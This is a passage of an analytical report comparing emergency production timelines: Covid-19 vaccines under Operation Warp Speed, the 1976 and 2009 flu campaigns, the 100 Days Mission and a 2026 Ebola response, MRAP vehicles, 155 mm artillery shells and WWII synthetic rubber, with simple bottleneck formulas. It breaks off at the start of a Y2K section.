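GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that the vaccine companies mostly followed the usual steps but overlapped them. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before moving on, but this time it took three weeks. At least half began testing on people before completing certain animal studies. They relied on results from other vaccines that used the same technology, or ran the animal studies at the same time as the human trials.

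One company also skipped the search for the smallest dose that would work. It picked a dose with a good chance of success and accepted that this might use more vaccine per person than necessary. This saves time in trials, but each batch could protect fewer people while vaccine is scarce.

The most expensive overlap was making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. A company would not normally take that risk, because most candidates fail. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an analysis in which about a third of the infectious-disease vaccines that entered human trials reached the public. The government therefore carried much of the financial risk and backed six candidates using three technologies. If each independently had a one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 91%. The real figure was probably lower, since all six targeted the same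 protein and could have failed together.

The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. It agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. Pfizer therefore carried more of the risk itself.

Early production still left a shortage. By 31 January 2021, seven weeks after the first authorisation, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million goal. GAO reported that existing vaccine plants were mostly busy before the pandemic and that too few facilities could fill and seal vials. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Officials gave priority to 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, the law used for ventilators, and asked for 16 military staff to do quality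 control at two plants. These measures helped, but a company representative told GAO that output of a product as complex as a vaccine generally has to build up gradually.

The delay did serious harm because the deadliest American wave peaked in January 2021, when few people had received both doses. By 5 February the country had recorded 449,020 Covid-19 deaths. Even so, the vaccines did far more good than the ventilators, most of which went into storage. *Pandemic preparedness and response* cites an estimate that vaccines saved over 14 million lives worldwide in their first year.

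### Why trial time sets a lower limit

A phase 3 vaccine trial gives half the participants the vaccine and the other half a placebo, and then waits for people to catch the disease. Researchers cannot calculate how well the vaccine works until enough of them have fallen ill. If each half has $n$ people, a fraction $\lambda$ of unprotected people falls ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a fraction $e$ of cases, the time needed to collect $E$ cases is roughly

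$$t = \frac{E}{n\lambda(2 - e)} \text{ months.}$$

Suppose a trial has 15,000 vaccinated and 15,000 unvaccinated people, needs 150 cases, and tests a vaccine that is 95% effective. If 0.5% of the unvaccinated people fall ill each month, the trial takes about 1.9 months to reach 150 cases. If only 0.05% do, it takes 19 months.

The covid-19 trials were quick partly because the virus was so widespread. Moderna counted 196 cases among about 30,000 volunteers, 185 of them in the placebo group. Pfizer counted 170 among about 43,000, 162 of them in the placebo group. Both trials began in late July 2020 and continued recruiting into the large American wave that autumn. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* lists "overwhelmingly high global incidence" among the reasons for the speed. A country that had suppressed the virus would have had to run its trial elsewhere.

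A severe epidemic shortens a vaccine trial's wait for cases but not its other fixed intervals. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart and Moderna's 28. The FDA then wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, because most side effects appear within about six weeks. Together these intervals take at least 80 days from a typical participant's first injection, not counting recruitment and review. Extra money can pay for more volunteers, but it can't shorten the two months of observation.

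A challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, avoids waiting for volunteers to catch the disease naturally. It needs far fewer people and no epidemic. But it requires a safe dose of the virus and volunteers unlikely to become seriously ill, which is hard to ensure with a new disease that has no good treatment. British researchers infected their first covid-19 volunteers in March 2021, after vaccination had begun.

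This is a serious constraint on defence against an engineered virus. Before the virus is released, nobody is catching it, so an ordinary phase 3 trial cannot produce a result. Defenders could prepare a vaccine and test its safety and the antibodies it produces, but they would learn how well it protects people only after an attack.

### What existed before January 2020

The 338 days from sequence to first public dose do not include years of earlier work. *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*, published by Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, credits research on SARS and MERS, two related diseases that appeared in 2002 and 2012. That research had shown scientists which viral protein to target. In 2017, researchers working on MERS published a change to that protein that holds it in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna and its partners settled on a design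 in two days because they could apply the same change to the new virus.

Work on the vaccine technology had also begun years before the pandemic. Moderna had worked on mRNA since 2010, though regulators had not yet licensed any mRNA vaccine. All six Warp Speed companies told GAO that they used earlier experience with their technology to support steps they would normally have to repeat for each vaccine. One could use more than ten earlier animal safety studies. Janssen built its vaccine on the same base as its Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi made its vaccine with the same method as one of its seasonal flu vaccines.

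The trials also used existing sites. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes how organisers drew on existing resources to develop a national network for phase 3 covid-19 trials, conceived in April 2020 and officially backed in May. The first large trials opened in July. A programme that had to find hospitals, train staff and set up laboratories from nothing would have needed much longer.

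The head start was therefore about three years for the design trick, a decade for Moderna's mRNA work and 17 years or more for coronavirus research. These periods overlap, and it's unclear how much longer the vaccine would have taken without any one of them. For a rough comparison with ordinary vaccines, the mumps vaccine took four years to develop, rotavirus 15 and chickenpox 28. Researchers have known about HIV since the 1980s and still have no vaccine, so money and time don't guarantee success.

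In *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (Robertson, 2023), the Federation of American Scientists drew the same lesson from a meeting with Warp Speed's former leaders. A similar programme can push research into large-scale use, but only if the basic research already exists.

### Two flu campaigns without efficacy trials

Flu vaccines avoid most of the trial delay. Manufacturers change the strain every year, and regulators treat a new strain as a variation on a familiar product. They ask for evidence that it produces antibodies, which takes weeks to gather, instead of waiting for trial participants to catch flu. The American campaigns of 1976 and 2009 both relied on this.

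In early 1976 up to about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus related to one found in pigs, and one died. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in chicken eggs and tested it on several thousand volunteers that spring, but their insurers refused to cover claims for injuries. Congress moved the liability to the government in August, and injections began on 1 October.

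The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. In the autumn, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. With no epidemic, even a small risk outweighed the benefit, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people.

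The 1976 campaign succeeded on speed, vaccinating millions of people before the winter flu season, nine months after the first death. But officials had committed to mass vaccination on evidence from a single military base, without setting a point at which they would reconsider. Stockpiling the doses and waiting for a second outbreak would have avoided the vaccine injuries, since the virus did not return, though it would have slowed the response somewhat if it had.

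In 2009 a pandemic did occur, but the vaccine arrived late. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified the new H1N1 flu virus on 15 April. On 22 May the health department committed about $1 billion to vaccine ingredients and studies. That summer officials hoped to have 120 million doses by mid-October, but in August they cut the forecast to about 45 million. The virus grew poorly in the eggs used to make the vaccine, and manufacturers also had to finish the seasonal flu vaccine. The first people received doses on 5 October, and doctor visits for flu-like illness peaked less than three weeks later.

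The CDC estimated infections for periods of roughly a month during the autumn. The dose figures are the approximate totals the government had made available to the states by the end of each period.

| Period | New American cases (CDC's central estimate) | Total doses available at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April – 17 October 2009 | 22 million | About 11 million |
| 18 October – 14 November | 25 million | About 42 million |
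| 15 November – 12 December | 8 million | About 85 million |

By mid-November, 47 million of an eventual 61 million cases had occurred, and the country had enough doses for about one person in seven. Most of the vaccine arrived after the wave had passed, as most of the ventilators did in 2020. The estimate of cases by mid-November ranges from 34 to 67 million, but the conclusion holds across that range. Immunity also takes about two weeks to develop after vaccination, so protection came even later than the table indicates.

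Only about a quarter of Americans received the H1N1 vaccine, partly because demand fell once the wave had passed. Vaccination can go quickly when a proven vaccine is already in stock. In 1947, New York City vaccinated millions of people against smallpox within weeks.

Countries saved time in the flu campaigns by skipping efficacy trials. In 2009, the first public dose came 173 days after the first identified case, about half the 338 days between the virus's genetic sequence and the first dose in 2020. The 2009 vaccine still took that long because it was grown in eggs, which is slow. An mRNA vaccine that didn't need an efficacy trial might be faster than both.

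### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 group of rich countries has endorsed the goal, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and charities that funds vaccine development, leads the work on vaccines. A vaccine meets the goal when it is ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production, which is well before half coverage.

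CEPI's *What will it take?* argues that a covid-19 vaccine in 100 days would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, compared with almost 70 million by December. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because the first doses don't stop an epidemic. The United States took 125 days from the first public dose to reach half of adults.

CEPI (2022) estimated that combining the best existing methods could cut development to about 250–300 days if scientists already had experience with a related germ and a fast vaccine technology. This estimate assumes that phase 3 must finish before authorisation, so getting to 100 days would require regulators to change what evidence they accept.

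The plan relies on doing as much as possible before an outbreak. Scientists would make prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses and test them for safety in people. When a new member of the family appeared, they would swap in its genetic code and could go straight to an efficacy trial. Regulators might also accept a blood marker, such as antibody levels, as evidence of protection, roughly as they already do for flu vaccines, if researchers had already shown that the marker predicts protection in that virus family.

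Anthony Fauci led American infectious-disease research during the pandemic. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he said a vaccine could probably be shown to work within 100 days if there were enough cases, though perhaps without a 30,000-person trial. He doubted that manufacturers could make enough doses for everyone by then, and said that making that many had taken 300 days under Warp Speed.

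The latest independent assessment, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), was published in January and concludes that the target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines are the best-funded part of the mission, but combined research funding for vaccines, treatments and tests fell again in the 2024 financial year, before the larger cuts of 2025. The secretariat also warns that the systems for activating a response have not been tested enough. Its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) adds that most candidates have stalled at phase 1 and that the effort depends on American money. The secretariat exists to promote the mission, so it has a reason to stress the need for funding, but CEPI's experience later in 2026 supports its doubts.

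### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola, began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026. There was no approved vaccine for it, although there was one for a related virus. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the early response from inside CEPI, which was funding three vaccines within two weeks of the emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of one of them to start trials. The first volunteers received doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014.

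On day 100 there was still no approved vaccine. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute, entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. The World Health Organization expected results in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*.

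About 197 days passed between the emergency declaration and that trial, compared with the 198 days Moderna needed in 2020 to get from the sequence to phase 3. The two periods start from different events, and a trial is much harder to run in eastern Congo than in the United States. In Congo, health workers faced violence, and contact tracers had not been following many of the new patients. Still, the mission had not noticeably shortened this part of the process in its most demanding test so far.

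The trial's design reduces its dependence on infections. Researchers vaccinate the contacts of confirmed patients, who are much more likely than other people to catch the disease, so the trial needs fewer participants to show an effect. The method requires good contact tracing, and Lurie and Kelland called the tracing on the ground far from robust.

The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by the end of November, many times the number of cases, so production was not the obstacle this time. Fauci's concern applies to a pandemic in which everyone needs a dose, but a much smaller supply can protect contacts and health workers in a local outbreak.

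A vaccine that has already reached human trials can go into use much sooner. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that when Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, health workers there began receiving an experimental vaccine within 10 days of the outbreak's declaration. The Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied over 2,700 doses. This was the fastest deployment among these vaccine cases, but it was small, and the vaccine was unproven and had already taken years to develop.

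### American cuts to mRNA research

Since 2025 the American government has withdrawn much of its support for mRNA, the technology behind its two fastest vaccines. It cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, and CEPI replaced $54.3 million of that, about 8%, according to TimesLIVE's *Vaccines are a national security issue, says global health official* (2026). In August 2025 the health department ended about another $500 million of mRNA vaccine contracts. It also closed Project NextGen, a programme for better covid-19 vaccines, and research centres for antiviral drugs. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat counts these closures among the disruptions to the 100 Days Mission.

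Private investment also suffered. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed itself a little over a week later. NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (2026) reported that Moderna was holding back some planned research and that investors in smaller mRNA companies were frightened. Most of those companies have 20 or 30 employees, so a year without funding could close them and disperse the staff an emergency programme would need.

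Development of mRNA vaccines has continued. The FDA approved the mRNA flu vaccine on 5 August 2026, and BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026) reported that companies and investors were more confident after the approval and a successful cancer trial. CEPI is also paying for Moderna's Bundibugyo candidate. If the FDA treats a new strain in an mRNA vaccine as it treated the egg-grown strains of 2009, manufacturers could respond to a future flu pandemic without an efficacy trial or eggs. Nobody has tried this in an emergency, and the cancelled bird flu programme was the most direct preparation for it.

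The cuts weaken preparations against other viruses more, because prototype vaccines earn little money between outbreaks and depend on public funding. Distribution, the last stage, has problems too. AP's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* reports that the CDC issued no recommendation on the new flu vaccine after a court suspended the expert panel that normally advises it. Routine vaccination continues because private insurers now follow the advice of medical societies, but in a pandemic, someone would have to decide quickly who gets the first doses.

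## Three production drives: armoured vehicles, artillery shells and synthetic rubber

Ventilator makers could use car plants, but some defences need machinery that other industries can't supply. Three American production drives differed widely in how much of this machinery they needed. In 2007 the Pentagon ordered thousands of blast-resistant trucks, which several companies already knew how to build. Since 2022 the US Army has been trying to increase its production of artillery shells sevenfold, which requires new forges and explosives plants. In 1942 the government set out to build an entire synthetic rubber industry, because Japan was capturing the plantations that grew most of the world's natural rubber.

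| Event | Mine-resistant vehicles | 155 mm shells | Synthetic rubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat recognised | February 2005 | February 2022 | June 1940 |
| Decision | May 2007 | November 2022 at the latest | January 1942 |
| First useful deployment | October 2007 (5 months) | By October 2023 (11 months) | April 1942 (3 months) |
| Half coverage | About autumn 2008 (17 months) | Not reached by July 2026 (44 months) | About the start of 1944 (24 months) |
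| Near-complete coverage | 85% by July 2009 (26 months) | Not reached | Early 1945 (36 months) |

The months in brackets are counted from the decision. For the vehicles, coverage means the share of about 16,000 that had reached troops in the field. For shells and rubber, coverage means monthly output as a share of the planned rate, because armies use up shells and tyres continually.

### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

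In mid-2008 roadside bombs and similar devices were causing about 75% of American combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan 2009) is the auditors' account to Congress of how the Pentagon had responded. The usual patrol vehicle, the Humvee, sat low and had a flat underside that took the full force of an explosion. A mine-resistant vehicle, or MRAP, sits higher and has a V-shaped underside that deflects much of the blast sideways. South Africa had used such vehicles since the 1970s.

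Marine commanders sent an urgent request for 1,169 better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps decided that Humvees with extra armour would be enough. Commanders kept asking for something stronger over the next 18 months, and in November 2006 the Corps ordered its first 144 mine-resistant vehicles from a single company. Early in 2007 it signed contracts with nine companies and ordered four test vehicles from each. One of the nine could not deliver in time, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements.

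In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, declared the vehicles the Pentagon's most important purchase. He gave them a priority rating that obliged suppliers to fill orders for them before other orders. The Pentagon also paid to expand steel and tyre production because it expected shortages of both, and the Army allowed armour steel from more countries. Some manufacturers bought steel and built new facilities at their own risk, before they had firm orders. The military's requirement grew to more than 16,000 vehicles.

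| Date | Vehicles made or delivered (total) | Vehicles in the field |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | 10 | – |
| End of 2007 | – | About 1,500 |
| March 2008 | 6,935 | – |
| May 2008 | 9,121 | – |
| July 2008 | – | About 6,600 |
| July 2009 | 16,204 | 13,848 |

Manufacturers averaged about 500 vehicles a month up to March 2008, and roughly 1,100 a month that spring. The July 2008 field count comes from GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). If deliveries continued at a steady rate after that, about 10,000 vehicles were in the field at the end of 2008. The field count trailed well behind production because a government site in South Carolina had to fit each vehicle with radios and other equipment for combat, and the Army and Marines then had to ship it overseas.

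The recognition lag, from the commanders' request to Gates's order, was 27 months. After the order, troops had their first usable units within 5 months and half of the vehicles within about 17. These figures somewhat understate production time, because factories were already at work in May 2007. Using the November 2006 order instead gives a lag of 21 months, then 11 months to the first usable units and about 23 to half of the vehicles. On either count, the Marines waited much longer for a decision than for the first vehicles. Their original request was also only about 7% of the eventual total, so the factories of 2007 could have met it in a few months.

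An internal Marine Corps study blamed "gross mismanagement" for the delay and concluded that hundreds of Marines had been killed or injured as a result. According to 6abc's *Study* (2008), an Associated Press report, officials had rejected the request because each truck cost about a million dollars and because they saw it as a threat to other vehicle programmes. The study is one civilian official's judgement of his own organisation, but the dates in GAO's account agree with the study's central complaint.

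GAO attributed the speed after 2007 to proven technology, a short list of requirements, competition between manufacturers and the government's decision to install the radios itself. The Pentagon also overlapped stages, as the covid-19 vaccine companies later did. It ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began in earnest, and thousands more before testing ended. Sullivan warned that other programmes could not copy two of the main causes, the emergency funding and the top priority rating, which would give no advantage if every programme had first claim on steel.

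Army testers rated every variant of the vehicles as protective but criticised their size, weight and mobility. Having several designs complicated maintenance, and crews found the vehicles poorly suited to narrow city streets and rough ground, though most of the more than 300 soldiers in an earlier survey liked them.

Whether MRAPs saved many lives is disputed. Pentagon officials credited them with saving thousands, but in 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in Army units with different vehicles and disagreed. They found that replacing lightly armoured vehicles with moderately armoured ones saved lives, but saw no clear further improvement from MRAPs, which cost about three times as much as the moderately armoured vehicles. Both claims are hard to test because commanders tended to send the best-protected vehicles to the most dangerous roads, and violence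 in Iraq was already falling when most MRAPs arrived. A defence can look useless simply because it arrived after the worst danger had passed.

Truck making is a large civilian industry. Cancian and colleagues estimated that American factories working at emergency rates would take an average of 8.4 years to replace the military's existing stock of major weapons, compared with 13.8 years at normal rates. Wheeled vehicles and other equipment with civilian counterparts appeared to take less time than purely military systems.

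### 155 mm artillery shells since 2022

No civilian industry makes artillery shells. The 155 mm shell, named for its diameter, is the standard heavy artillery round of the United States and its allies. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants made about 14,000 a month.

By 2026 the United States had given Ukraine more than 3 million shells. Training, testing and sales to other countries brought the total drawn from US stocks to more than 3.6 million, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Even if nobody fired or sold another shell, American plants would need 21 years to replace them at the pre-war rate, or three years at 100,000 a month.

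The Pentagon adopted that figure as its target for October 2025. Congress provided $5 billion to expand and modernise production, according to the U.S. Army's *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*.

| Date | Shells per month |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion | About 14,000 |
| October 2023 | About 28,000 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 |
| July 2026 | 36,000 |
| Target for October 2025 | 100,000 |

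Army officials gave the October 2023 figure at the time. Output had therefore doubled within 20 months of the invasion, mostly through existing plants, but it rose by less than a third in the next two and a half years. An Army representative confirmed that the March 2026 figure still held in July, according to the Polish defence report *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* (Portal Obronny). The Army had moved the deadline to mid-2026 and missed that one too, according to a weaker source, VPK.name's Russian summary *США не выполнили план по наращиванию производства 155-мм артиллерийских снарядов* (2026).

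#### Shell bodies

A finished round depends on several supply chains. One plant forges and machines the hollow steel body, and another fills it with explosive, assembles it and packs it. Other plants make the fuze, the primer and the propellant charge that drives the shell out of the gun.

The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the whole effort in DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). According to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026), the inspector general identified the steel bodies as "the limiting factor" for reaching the target. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant:

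| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Actual per month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The Mesquite plant accounts for a little over half of the shortfall in shell bodies. The Army ordered it from the defence company General Dynamics in November 2022 and held an opening ceremony in May 2024. By March 2026, 40 months after the order, the plant had cost the Army $469 million and had not made one shell body that met the contract's specifications.

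The failure began with an attempt to save time. Machines for making the newer M795 shell would have taken a long time to order, so General Dynamics proposed adapting available machines designed for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958. Army officials knew the process was unproven and told the inspector general that they had seen the plant as a "high-risk, high-reward" opportunity. They also trusted the company because it had made shell bodies at Scranton for 20 years, although staff there reported problems with maintenance and delays.

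General Dynamics missed its first milestones within seven months of the contract. The Army halted work from August 2025 until the end of April 2026. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that General Dynamics will spend $200 million of its own money and replace the machinery supplied by its Turkish partner, Repkon. The new plan is for 20,000 shell bodies a month instead of 30,000, with no firm date, and foreign customers would buy much of the output. The Army expects other suppliers to provide another 9,000 a month by December 2028.

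The Mesquite case is evidence against the Army's decision to depend on one company and an unproven process without holding a competition, and not against haste in general. The Pentagon had bought armoured vehicles just as hastily, but it relied on technology that already worked and ordered test vehicles from nine companies.

Steel bodies cannot be the whole explanation, however. The four plants were making about 46,000 bodies a month, about 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Some of the extra bodies may still have been in process. But the Army had also missed its target for filling and packing shells, so that stage may also have limited output.

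#### Explosives, propellant and barrels

Several other plants opened too late for the 2025 deadline or have yet to open:

| Input | What the plant should supply | Opened or due | Months after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers for propellant charges | 80,000 a month, Indiana | February 2026 | 48 |
| Filling and packing | 12,000 shells a month, Kansas | April 2026 | 50 |
| Filling and packing, all sites | 140,000 shells a month | December 2027 | 70 |
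| TNT | First American output since 1986, Kentucky | November 2028 | 81 |
| Extra shell bodies | 9,000 a month, several suppliers | December 2028 | 82 |

The Indiana plant makes the containers that protect propellant charges on their way to the gun, and it should more than double its owner's output, according to DVIDS's *Lexington leaders attend grand opening of upgraded munitions facility*. The Army spent $36 million on the Kansas plant, which Chambers (2026) describes in *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*. The 12,000 a month is that plant's output at full capacity, which it had not reached when it opened. Construction of a larger, $635 million complex at the Army's ammunition plant in Iowa began only in 2026, as Pen City Current's *IAAP breaks dirt on new facility* (2026) reports.

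A lost production capability can take years to restore, as with TNT. The United States stopped making it in 1986 and came to depend on foreign suppliers. In November 2024 the Army gave Repkon's American subsidiary a $435 million contract to design and build a plant in Kentucky, which is due to be complete four years later, according to TRT World's *Turkish firm Repkon expands presence in US with $435 million army contract*. It may take longer, since Repkon also supplied the machinery that failed at Mesquite. The Army could presumably buy TNT abroad in the meantime, so the lack of a domestic plant does not by itself stop shell production, but it leaves the supply dependent on other countries' decisions.

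Firing more shells would also wear out more gun barrels. Watervliet Arsenal in New York is the US Army's only source of large howitzer barrels. In 2024 Ukraine needed more than 30 new barrels a month for one type of American howitzer alone, and the Pentagon admitted that Watervliet could not keep up. Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that the Army was asking companies in October 2026 whether they could make up to 10 barrels a month within three years. Even a company that started at once would not reach that rate until late 2029, more than seven years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Army had spent most of those years expanding production of ammunition, which guns with worn-out barrels cannot use.

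France faces obstacles similar to those in the United States. It made 30,000 shells a year in 2022 and makes 60,000 now, and in November 2026 it ordered an expansion to 150,000 a year by 2029. The only French company that can make the hollow shell bodies had entered receivership two weeks before that order. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that the government was discussing a rescue with four possible buyers.

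A government can avoid part of this problem by watching every input from the start. In November 2026 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces needed (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). A government can also redesign the weapon to suit ordinary factories. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* contrasts complex missiles, whose makers need several years to expand, with new low-cost missiles intended to be produced at commercial speed. The Pentagon signed a framework agreement for some of these in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether they will arrive faster.

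### Synthetic rubber, 1942 to 1944

In 1942 the United States needed a synthetic rubber industry as well as extra factories. Rubber went into tyres, hoses, seals and gas masks, and about 90% of the American supply came from South-East Asia. Japan attacked the region in December 1941 and controlled most of its plantations by March 1942.

The government had anticipated the danger and set up the Rubber Reserve Company in June 1940 to build a stockpile. In 1941 it arranged for the four largest tyre companies to build small synthetic rubber plants. In January 1942 it raised the goal to 400,000 tons a year, and within months it doubled that goal. The recognition lag was about 19 months, although the government spent that time buying natural rubber and ordering the small plants.

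#### The chemistry that already existed

Chemists at the German company IG Farben had developed Buna S, a promising synthetic rubber made from butadiene and styrene, by 1930. Germany then took most of a decade to go from the laboratory to large factories. Standard Oil of New Jersey obtained American rights to the patents, and tyre makers worked on rubbers of their own. Goodrich was already selling tyres with some synthetic content in 1940.

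In December 1941 the main companies agreed to share their patents and research. By March 1942 they had settled on a common recipe of about three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Workers mixed the two chemicals in soapy water inside a reactor, where the chemicals joined into long chains and formed tiny particles of rubber. Workers separated the particles from the water, dried them and pressed them into bales. The government owned the plants, so it could insist on one product, and engineers could copy a plant design at other sites.

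Firestone made the programme's first rubber in Akron, Ohio, in April 1942, about three months after the January decision. It could do so only because the government had ordered its plant the year before. The three months, like the 22 days GM took to make its first ventilators, cover only the end of a longer process.

#### The Baruch committee

The programme soon ran into a dispute over raw materials. Manufacturers could make butadiene from petroleum or from alcohol, and farm-state politicians wanted the government to use alcohol from surplus grain. In August 1942 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill to create a separate agency for this and appointed a committee made up of the financier Bernard Baruch, who led it, and the presidents of Harvard and MIT.

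The committee reported on 10 September, after five weeks. It calculated that the country had 578,000 tons of natural rubber on 1 July 1942 and could import about 53,000 more by the end of 1943. The armed forces and other essential users would need 842,000 tons in the same period, even if private motorists received no new tyres. The factories therefore had to make at least 211,000 tons before 1 January 1944.

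Baruch and his colleagues advised the government to continue with the plants it had begun rather than switch to newer processes that looked better on paper. They also told it to add capacity and put one official in charge, and they recommended nationwide petrol rationing to save tyres by reducing driving. Rationing took effect nationally in December, long before the factories could make much rubber.

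#### Plants and output

The programme needed separate plants for butadiene, for styrene and for combining them into rubber. Butadiene took the longest. The plants that made it from petroleum needed valves, compressors and heat exchangers, which makers of aviation fuel and builders of escort ships also wanted. The plants that made it from alcohol were simpler to build. They began producing early in 1943 and supplied most of that year's butadiene. Alcohol cost more than petroleum, so the government was paying more per ton to get the rubber sooner.

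| Year | American synthetic rubber output (long tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | About 8,000 |
| 1942 | About 22,000 |
| 1943 | About 230,000 |
| 1944 | About 750,000 |
| 1945 | About 820,000 |

A long ton is 1,016 kilograms. The totals include oil-resistant rubbers, which companies already made in small amounts. In 1941 only a few hundred tons were suitable for ordinary tyres.

Output in 1943 only slightly exceeded the gap the committee had calculated. The programme built about 50 plants for roughly $700 million, and the big plants took only about a year each to build. Yet reaching half the planned rate took two years from the January decision, and for most of that time the country relied on stocks, recycled rubber and rationing. Synthetic rubber was also inferior in some uses. Heavy truck tyres made from it overheated, so manufacturers still had to mix in natural rubber.

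The conditions were unusually favourable. A country fighting a world war could give the programme priority over nearly everything else, and Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, observes that America then had a large, underused industrial base and fairly secure supply chains. He thinks neither would be easy to reproduce today. The two years it took to reach half the planned output are therefore closer to a best case for a new heavy industry than to an average, and even that is longer than an 18-month takeoff.

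### Output waits for the slowest input

The same arithmetic governs all three drives. Suppose a product needs $k$ inputs, and the supply of input $i$ is enough for $q_i$ finished units a month. Output is then

$$Q = \min(q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_k).$$

A hypothetical country that can forge 50,000 shell bodies a month, fill 40,000 and make propellant for 80,000 can produce only 40,000 finished shells a month. Doubling its forges would not raise output, and doubling its filling plants would raise it only to 50,000, because the forges would then be the limit. Harrison makes the same point about mobilising for war, in which money, workers, factories or political support can each become the bottleneck.

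The minimum also explains why production drives so often run late. If a drive needs five new plants, and each independently has an 80% chance of opening on time, the chance that all five do is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. A planner who looks at each plant separately would think the schedule fairly safe. A shared cause, such as a shortage of skilled welders, could also make the plants more likely to be late together. The schedule depends on the number of inputs as well as how hard each is to produce, and a truck assembled from parts already on sale needs fewer new plants than a shell.

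Money helps up to a point. It can pay for night shifts, for duplicate suppliers and for work on several plants at once. But some steps in building a specialised plant must follow one another. Engineers have to design a press before a foundry can cast its parts, and they cannot test the first shell bodies until the press is in place. A rough formula for the building time is

$$T = T_0 + \frac{K}{M},$$

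where $M$ is the budget, $K$ is the amount of work that extra money can speed up, and $T_0$ is the time for the steps that it cannot. Take an invented plant with a $T_0$ of 24 months that takes 48 months on its normal budget. Doubling the budget cuts the time to 36 months, but multiplying it by ten only cuts it to about 26.

Nobody has measured $T_0$ for these plants, and the formula ignores the possibility that rushing makes mistakes more likely. At Mesquite the Army tried to reduce $T_0$ by using machines that already existed, and it lost more time than it could have saved. Making butadiene from alcohol was also meant to reduce $T_0$, and it worked because chemists already understood the process. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions* compares four weapons whose production grew at very different rates after 2022, which is further evidence that the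 limit varies from product to product.

A government can also start the slowest step before it knows whether it will need the product. The small rubber plants of 1941 produced the first rubber within five months of Pearl Harbor, though they would have looked wasteful if Japan had never attacked.

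## A repair with a fixed deadline: Y2K, 1996 to 2000

Unlike the three production drives, which made new equipment, the Y2K ("year 2000") effort repaired existing computers to a fixed deadline. The American government's share is the easiest to time, because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reported progress to Congress every three months.

### The two-digit year

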